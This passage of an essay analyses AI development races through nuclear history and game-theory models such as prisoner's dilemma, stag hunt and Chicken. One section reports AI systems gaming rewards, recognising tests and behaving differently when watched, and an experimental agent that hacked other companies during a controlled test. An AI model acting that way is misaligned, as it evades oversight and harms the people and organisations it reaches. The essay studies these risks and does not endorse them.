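Nine years later, physicists from the same laboratory did make a serious error. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The physicists had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, about 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel was lithium combined with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the rarer form of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers were counting on this reaction and assumed that the more common form, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But the very fast neutrons in a fusion explosion split lithium-7 too, producing helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than they thought. According to Ord, the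 lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

Radioactive fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account written soon after the test and now on the Future of Life Institute's website, reported that several hundred people had radiation poisoning.

Ord argues that Castle Bravo should lower confidence in the ignition calculation, because the bomb's designers had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion than the people who made that calculation. The comparison is only partly fair, since an error of a factor of three would not have mattered to an argument with a margin of 150 million. But the designers left out a whole reaction, and a margin based on known reactions does not protect against an unknown one. The case for ignoring ignition was very strong, though not quite as certain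 as Bethe made it sound.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain when the United States tested Castle Bravo. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with lithium fuel seven months earlier, and the United States wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. But there is no clear evidence that the designers overlooked lithium-7 because they were in a hurry.

### A technology that might act against its owner

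A nuclear weapon endangers its owner mainly through accidents and an enemy's response. An AI system that can act by itself could also harm everyone, including its owner, through its own behaviour. Rendall and colleagues consider this the only danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, but the score only approximates what they want. Capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a developer cannot tell from that behaviour which goal a system has learned. A system that has learned the wrong goal can do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has no malice towards ants but floods their anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

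Physicists could rule out igniting the atmosphere because they understood the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate a worst case. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI system will do, so developers rely on tests. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will face, and that a system able to recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can already often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Häggström concludes that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, because a failed test still reveals a problem, although a pass becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at recognising tests.

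Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to attempt the calculation anyway. He calls the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", and PC Gamer reports that he estimates it at 90%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes estimating this probability from how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Such measurements would help compare methods of supervision, but they could not settle the question as the ignition calculation did, because no known law guarantees that results from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones.

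The AI risk also recurs, because each more capable system may be dangerous in a new way. If air cannot burn in one atomic test, it will not burn in the next test of the same size. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development as a whole leads to extinction. If companies instead accepted a 2% chance for each new model, the chance of surviving *n* models would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th model. This assumes the risks are independent. The total risk would grow more slowly if all the models were safe or unsafe for the same underlying reason.

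### How likely developers think a loss of control is

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental AI agent had hacked into several other companies, including the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a controlled test, as Democracy Now! reported. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the incident in August. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward, already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

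Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

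Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the statement, went further. He compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, Axios reported. Many researchers shared some of this concern before the recent incidents. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

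Sceptics reply that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans seek dominance because evolution favoured it in social animals, and that machines will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. Others expect failures to start small, which would let engineers learn from them. The July incident partly supports this, since outsiders could investigate it afterwards and OpenAI could respond. Sceptics can also point out that figures such as Tegmark's 90% depend on assumptions about systems that do not exist.

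The incident counts against Zador and LeCun's argument, because OpenAI's agent broke into other companies' systems during a test even though evolution had given it no drive to dominate. Rendall and colleagues note that extra resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them as a means to something else. The argument that engineers will learn from small failures is stronger, but it holds only while people can still correct the systems that fail. These points don't establish how likely the danger is, but a government deciding how fast to develop AI cannot reasonably treat the probability as zero.

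### How a race could make it worse

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. Zhao had in mind the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That is a poor precedent, since the physicists investigated the danger before going ahead and Compton said he would rather have lost the war than take that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which officials accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems worse. A 10% chance is more than 30,000 times the limit in Buck's article.

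Most simply, a race adds to the danger by cutting the time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Companies in a race also have a reason to move people and chips from safety research to making their systems more capable.

A race also makes test results less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's systems stay below the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Tests can show that the company is about to exceed that level, but this helps only if the company can then stop. A company that believes stopping means losing the race may run the tests and ignore the results.

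Competitors also keep secrets. Suppose an American company discovers that a common training method makes systems deceptive. Everyone would be safer if Chinese developers knew, but publishing the finding might reveal how the company trains its best models. Secrecy would also keep outside experts from checking a company's reasoning, and Ord criticised the same lack of outside checking in the ignition case. Miles Brundage has also warned of the dangers of unrestrained competition, and Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it much harder for the United States and China to do safety research together.

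The least cautious competitor can decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead. A group can reduce this danger by deciding together. In March 1939 Fermi wanted to publish findings on the nuclear chain reaction, but Szilard and Teller did not, and Ord recounts that Fermi gave way to the majority. But the agreement covered only those three, so it could not stop the Paris group from publishing.

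### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, because he expects a country that is well ahead to "cash in" part of its lead on safety work at the critical moment. Some safety researchers add that the most useful safety work needs the most advanced AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants, and that slowing AI down would therefore slow this work too.

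The argument depends on how much more the final months are worth for safety work than earlier ones. Suppose developers would take eight years to reach a dangerous level of capability without a race, and that a race cuts this to four years but leaves the winner six months to spend on safety. The racers then have 54 months for safety work, compared with 96 for the slower developers. Racing is better for safety only if each of the last six months is worth more than eight earlier ones. This may be true if AI assistants become very good at safety research. But slower developers would also have longer with each advanced system, so the racers' final months would have to be worth even more. The case for slowing down is much weaker if a rival would race regardless, because one country's restraint would not then bring the full eight years. A few months in a laboratory also cannot replace the time that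 legislatures need to write laws.

A leader must also choose to use its lead to slow down, and leaders have only sometimes done so. In 1952 the United States was ahead in the race for the hydrogen bomb, and a panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush proposed postponing the first full test to see whether the Soviet Union would agree to a ban. The government refused and tested the bomb in November. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable design for another three years, so the United States could have waited for months without losing its lead.

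The best example of an AI company using its lead to improve safety is OpenAI's release of GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it the following March, using part of the time for safety testing. In 2023, while still ahead, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

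Altman said that the July 2026 breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions show that leading companies will sometimes accept delays. But OpenAI paused only after one of its agents had attacked other companies. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to stop before the dangerous system has done anything wrong, when it would lose the most by stopping.

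## The race as a game

A leader that stops while its rival carries on may lose the race without making anyone safer. Whether it should stop depends on what it expects the rival to do, and the rival faces the same problem. Strategists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, to analyse arms races since the 1950s. Researchers have built several models of a race to AGI. Their results differ on whether a greater danger of catastrophe would slow the race, mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about what happens if both sides wait.

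### One table, three games

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the country choosing the row and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So each country races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither talks than if both do. Promising to hold back does not help, because each country does best by breaking its promise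 while the other keeps its own.

Now suppose that racing might lead to a loss of control that would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. Let the expected loss (the damage multiplied by its probability) be 1.5 for each country whenever at least one of them races. The middle column below shows the new payoffs to one country.

| | No shared loss | Loss of 1.5 if anyone races | Loss of 1.5 only if both race |
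|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| It alone holds back | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by racing. If the rival races, racing is still better, because the loss comes anyway. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. This is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare if they doubt the others.

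In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If the expected loss is *c*, a country that holds back gains *c* − 1 when the rival also holds back and loses 1 when the rival races. It should hold back if it thinks the rival will do the same with a probability above 1/*c*. It must therefore be more than two-thirds sure of its rival if the loss is 1.5, but only more than one-third sure if the loss is 3. If the loss is below 1, the country should race however much it trusts its rival, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

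In the last column, the loss comes only if both countries race, perhaps because one careful developer could contain the mistakes of a reckless one. A country now gets 1 by giving way to a racing rival and only 0.5 by racing against it. This is *Chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants to convince the other that he will not swerve, but they crash if neither does.

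### What kind of game the nuclear build-up was

Most scholars have treated the build-up of nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and nuclear crises as Chicken. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1971, and it is still standard. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classes races for new capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and brinkmanship as Chicken. In the opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls how the strategist Thomas Schelling pictured brinkmanship as two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither would deliberately light one, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely.

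The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states in a security dilemma may be in a stag hunt. In that game, each side would be content with mutual restraint, and builds weapons only because it fears the other will.

The superpowers' behaviour fits different games at different times. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint around 1950 as either a trick or a weakness, and would have pressed ahead either way. That is how a player behaves in a prisoner's dilemma. From 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, both sides largely kept to a treaty limiting missile defences. This looks more like a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma repeated for years by the same players, in which each may hold back for fear of what the other would do next time.

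Two countries in a stag hunt can also mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed US senators and found that they generally preferred mutual disarmament to arming alone, but believed that Soviet leaders most wanted to arm while the United States disarmed. If Soviet leaders had the same preference and believed the same of the United States, both countries could have kept building weapons that neither wanted.

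### The first model of an AI race

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that a journal published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

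A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake by setting its own safety level Δ below the leader's, which would give it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can be as safe as it likes until overtaking becomes worthwhile, which happens when the two are equal:

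s = Δ/e

With full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 50%. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 10%, so its victory brings disaster nine times in ten. If enmity falls by half, the leader can be twice as safe.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose 50% safety and five teams choose 20%. For two teams, the chance of disaster is therefore 50% when nobody knows who is ahead, but it averages 67% when everybody knows. The risk is higher because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

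That result challenges the conclusion, drawn from the missile gap, that better intelligence calms a race. But it depends on how the race is modelled. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a race in which a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. They find that openness about capabilities is usually safer than each side knowing only its own, except when a small lead is nearly enough to guarantee victory.

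Whether narrowing the gap between rivals adds to the danger depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is, according to the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). States in the model can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the danger falls if it draws level. A US lead of a few months over a hostile China could therefore be more dangerous than either parity or a very long lead. The model also implies that safety research may lead states to use riskier versions of a technology, much as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster.

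In a related model, Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that rivals can sometimes avoid a dangerous race if the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the risky technology. They don't need an outside enforcer as long as each gains more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it.

### When restraint becomes stable

Teams in the Oxford model choose how carefully to race, but not whether to race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would both choose to develop AGI more slowly and carefully. They assume that one of the two will build it. The first to do so gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*, which covers misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers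 did not intend), misuse and war between great powers.

Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If *c* is greater than the left-hand side, mutual restraint is stable, and the game is a stag hunt. For example, if the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates, accelerating alone is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, but restraint is stable if *c* is 3.

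In this example, the first-mover advantage is worth 8, and restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds 2, because accelerating adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of being first. A common summary of this result overstates the condition by saying that the loss must exceed the full first-mover advantage.

Mutual acceleration is also stable, however harmful it is. A country that slows down alone is less likely to win and still faces the same risk, because one racer is enough to create it. Abraham and colleagues list this last point as an assumption that could be wrong. If two racers were much more dangerous than one, the game could become Chicken, which they otherwise consider unrealistic for AGI.

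Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does. An expected cost of 1 made the single-round example a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated version with the same cost, ordinary AI products might earn each country 1 in every round without AGI if both are careful and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. With these numbers, their formula implies that restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the threat of lost future earnings to deter a country from accelerating. A pact that works while AGI is distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets near, and countries that foresee this may break it earlier.

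In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions of those who favor it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have good reason to attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's forces could also defeat its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

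Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, after correcting two transposed entries in the printed table, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that inspectors could miss a good deal of cheating without wrecking an agreement. The logic is right, but the one-in-nine figure depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

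A state might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If they consider all these outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the 20% risk to below 10% would reverse their choice.

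Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure how bad the catastrophe would be as a multiple of how good a safe victory would be. For equally matched rivals, when the loser of the race gets nothing and luck plays only a small part, their formulas give these results:

| Catastrophe compared with a safe victory | What the rivals do |
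|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times as large | Both race. |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they do not. |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses even if the other races. |

If one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, then for values between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races. A cautious leader could then lose to a reckless laggard.

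A country that "pauses" in this model can still win, with an 18% chance against an equal rival that races. A country that really halted would give up that chance, so the thresholds are probably too favourable to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern about AI more than willingness to give up an advantage. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

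### Companies that can slow down at any moment

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. In the model, safety research advances at a speed *g*, where 1 is a company's top speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

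Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger has a constant rate λ while AI is ahead of safety research, and there are three possibilities:

| Danger | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

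With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 0.9 of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier, because companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

When the danger is below the lower limit, the companies earn more if they all race than if they all pace, so they face no dilemma. Everyone else may still want them to slow down, because the companies in this model care only about their own profits.

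Hidden progress makes restraint harder. A company might train a powerful model and keep it internal for months, and its rivals would discover the cheating only after it had built a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. At high levels of danger, pacing can last however long the delay is, because each company wants to avoid the disaster whatever its rival is hiding.

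### Tan's race towards disaster

In all these models, greater danger makes restraint easier. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that greater danger would not slow a race that has already begun. In his model, AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster in which each side loses *D*.

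payoff to the leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff to the follower = −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the disaster as much as the leader does, so the disaster term is the same in both lines and cancels out when a racer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than *I*, which means that racers deploy once the prize exceeds I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires a prize greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, the thresholds are:

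| Cost of a disaster (D) | Racers deploy if the prize exceeds | Deployment has positive expected value if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 7 and a disaster means a loss of 10. The leader expects to lose 2.5 by deploying and the follower expects to lose 5, yet both rush to deploy. Making the disaster ten times worse does not change the point at which they deploy, but it greatly widens the range in which they expect to lose by doing so.

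In Tan's account, the prospect of a worse disaster helps deter nuclear attack but deters nobody in the AI race. A state considering a surprise nuclear attack has a chance π of destroying all its rival's weapons, and if it fails, it suffers harm *D* from retaliation. If it does not attack, its payoff is zero, because its own ability to retaliate keeps the rival from attacking. It therefore attacks only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers, making retaliation ten times worse raises this threshold from 12 to 102.

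Tan adds that the race gets worse when developers think they are safer than their rivals. If a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at π(self) and its rival's at π(rival), it has an extra reason to deploy first, worth D × (π(self) − π(rival)), where D is the loss from a disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a developer that fears a disaster more has a stronger reason to deploy first. Suppose a developer puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 10. The premium is then 1, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The developer would deploy even a system that was almost worthless to it, in order to keep its rival from going first.

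Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified building advanced AI partly as a way to keep less responsible people from leading. At most one developer can be the safest, though every developer can believe that it is.

Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little to slow the race. It would raise people's estimate of *D*, which does not affect the decision to deploy, and might even increase the saviour premium. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. OpenAI paused training after the July breach, and by September Altman and Musk had voiced support for Amodei's call to pace development, although voicing support is easy.

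### What happens if both can wait

Tan reaches a different result because he assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys, and he does not include a payoff for both sides waiting. In his model, a country that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the risk of disaster.

Suppose instead that both sides can wait, and that each then gets 0. If they both deploy, let each pay the cost and have an equal chance of being first. With a prize of 7 and the other numbers unchanged, the payoffs to one side are:

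| | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys alone | −2.5 | −47.5 |
| Its rival deploys alone | −5 | −50 |
| Both deploy | −4.25 | −49.25 |

Each side now does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait, and still does better by deploying if it expects its rival to deploy, so the game is a stag hunt. A side would deploy against a waiting rival only for a prize above 12 or 102, the thresholds Tan gave for a nuclear attack.

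The effect of a larger disaster is also reversed, so it strengthens the case for waiting. If a disaster means a loss of 10, a side should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 23%. If the loss is 100, a chance of about 1.6% is enough. The cancellation in Tan's model is correct algebra, but it holds only for a side that is certain its rival is about to deploy.

Tan says his model differs from the RAND model because Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. But racers can still stop if each can see that the other is stopping, and Tan accepts much of this when he discusses monitoring. He writes that if a leader can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can go back to weighing the benefits of deployment against the risks. He expects trouble near the end of the race, when a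 laggard that sees the leader about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Tan's assumption is most plausible for a race with many competitors, where at least one may deploy regardless of what the others do. It is less plausible for the United States and China, since China did not appear to be running a state crash programme for AGI in late 2026.

The winner-takes-all prize also encourages both sides to rush. Suppose an agreement guaranteed the loser 5/11 of the prize, or about 45%. With the harm from a disaster set at 10, either side would rush to deploy only if the prize exceeded 22, instead of 2. Above 22, deployment is also worthwhile for the two sides combined. Tan suggests dividing the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment to share the profits of AGI. Profits would be easier to share than military power, which governments fear losing most.

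Cooperation may still be possible when a model includes sabotage. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a single-round game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring more growth. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment, a result that agrees with the stag-hunt models.

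### How to tell which game it is

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a player that expects its rival to race will race too, so seeing companies and countries race does not show which game they are in. Players behave differently in the two games only when they are confident that their rival has stopped. They would then keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt. No leading AI developer has yet been in that position.

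Even for weapons, it is often hard to tell from history which game the countries were playing. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. This could mean that Soviet leaders preferred arming alone to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the treaty had no inspections, and some Soviet weapons scientists later said they had been sure that the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they may have preferred mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, and armed only because they mistakenly thought the Americans were doing so.

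How a government treats inspection is a better sign of which game it is in. In a stag hunt, a government that has stopped wants its rival to be able to confirm this, because the rival then has a reason to stop as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wants to inspect its rival without being inspected itself. A government that pays to develop ways of checking its own data centres, and offers to let a rival use them, gives much stronger evidence of being in a stag hunt than one that signs a declaration. A refusal to allow inspection is harder to interpret, because inspectors might also learn military secrets.

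Researchers could also try to estimate the numbers in the RAND formula. The easiest is probably the speed a developer gains by cutting safety work, since companies know how long their tests delay each release. If testing takes three weeks and the rival is four months behind, skipping the tests adds little to the chance of winning. The value of being first and the probability of losing control are much harder to estimate. Officials' beliefs about both matter more than the true figures, because officials act on their beliefs, as the participants in RAND's moonshot exercise did.

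Interviewers could repeat Plous's survey with American and Chinese officials, asking each to rank the four outcomes and then guess the other side's ranking. Public statements are a poor substitute. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he would race even if China stopped, but a president who privately preferred mutual restraint might say the same to strengthen his bargaining position. Kluth proposes that the two countries switch from Chicken to a stag hunt, but governments cannot simply choose their game. They would have to change the payoffs, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, or discover that they had misjudged each other's preferences.

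The leader could test whether the race is a stag hunt by delaying briefly in a way the rival can check. A two-week delay would use up only about an eighth of a four-month lead. If the rival matched it, that would be fairly weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a rival might match a small delay to encourage a larger one. If the rival kept going, the leader would learn less than it seems, because the rival might only have doubted that the delay was real.

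## Attacking a rival's programme before it succeeds

A state in a race can speed up, slow down, or try to destroy its rival's programme. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would let no country except its firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any other country that tried. Such an attack would have been preventive, since no rival yet had a bomb to use. Governments have since considered such attacks many times and carried out a few.

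### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would probably win could both gain by settling on terms close to the likely outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain, because no court will hold it to the terms once it has the power to demand better ones. This *commitment problem* can cause a war even between states that understand each other's strength and aims perfectly.

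Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it forever. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war now and a chance *p′* of winning one from next year on, and its cost of fighting is *c*. A benefit of 1 next year is worth δ today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a prize of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

value of attacking now = p/(1 − δ) − c

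value of peace, at most = 1 + δ(p′/(1 − δ) − c)

The 1 in the second line is the whole of this year's prize, which is the most the rising state can give up to avoid a war. From next year it will offer only enough to make fighting no better than accepting, so the term in brackets is the value of a war fought then. That term cannot fall below zero, because the declining state can always surrender the prize instead of fighting. With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

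| Chance of winning later (p′) | Cost of war (c) | Attack now | Peace, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

A small decline is therefore no reason for war. When the harm from fighting is set at 1, attacking is worthwhile only if the later chance of winning is below about 43%.

Suppose a declining state has an even chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance in a year. Both sides would prefer a lasting bargain to a war, since an equal split forever would be worth 5 to each and a war now only 4. The rising state might offer that split sincerely, but a year later it could demand 90% of the prize, and the declining state would do no better by fighting. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks while the odds are even.

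A higher cost of war removes the incentive to attack. Even a state that expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% should not attack if war would cost it more than 4, and a nuclear-armed rival can easily raise the expected cost above that.

### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

After 1945 the United States was the declining state, because its atomic monopoly was bound to end. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that many American officials expected their lead to shrink, and that talk of preventive war spread widely inside the government after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

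The argument became public in August 1950, when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

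Officials also had practical reasons not to attack first. NSC-68, a secret policy review from April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

Eisenhower returned to the question in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device. He wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force leaders to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower rejected it. He asked a group of officers what they would do after a victory that left the region from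 the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out preventive war.

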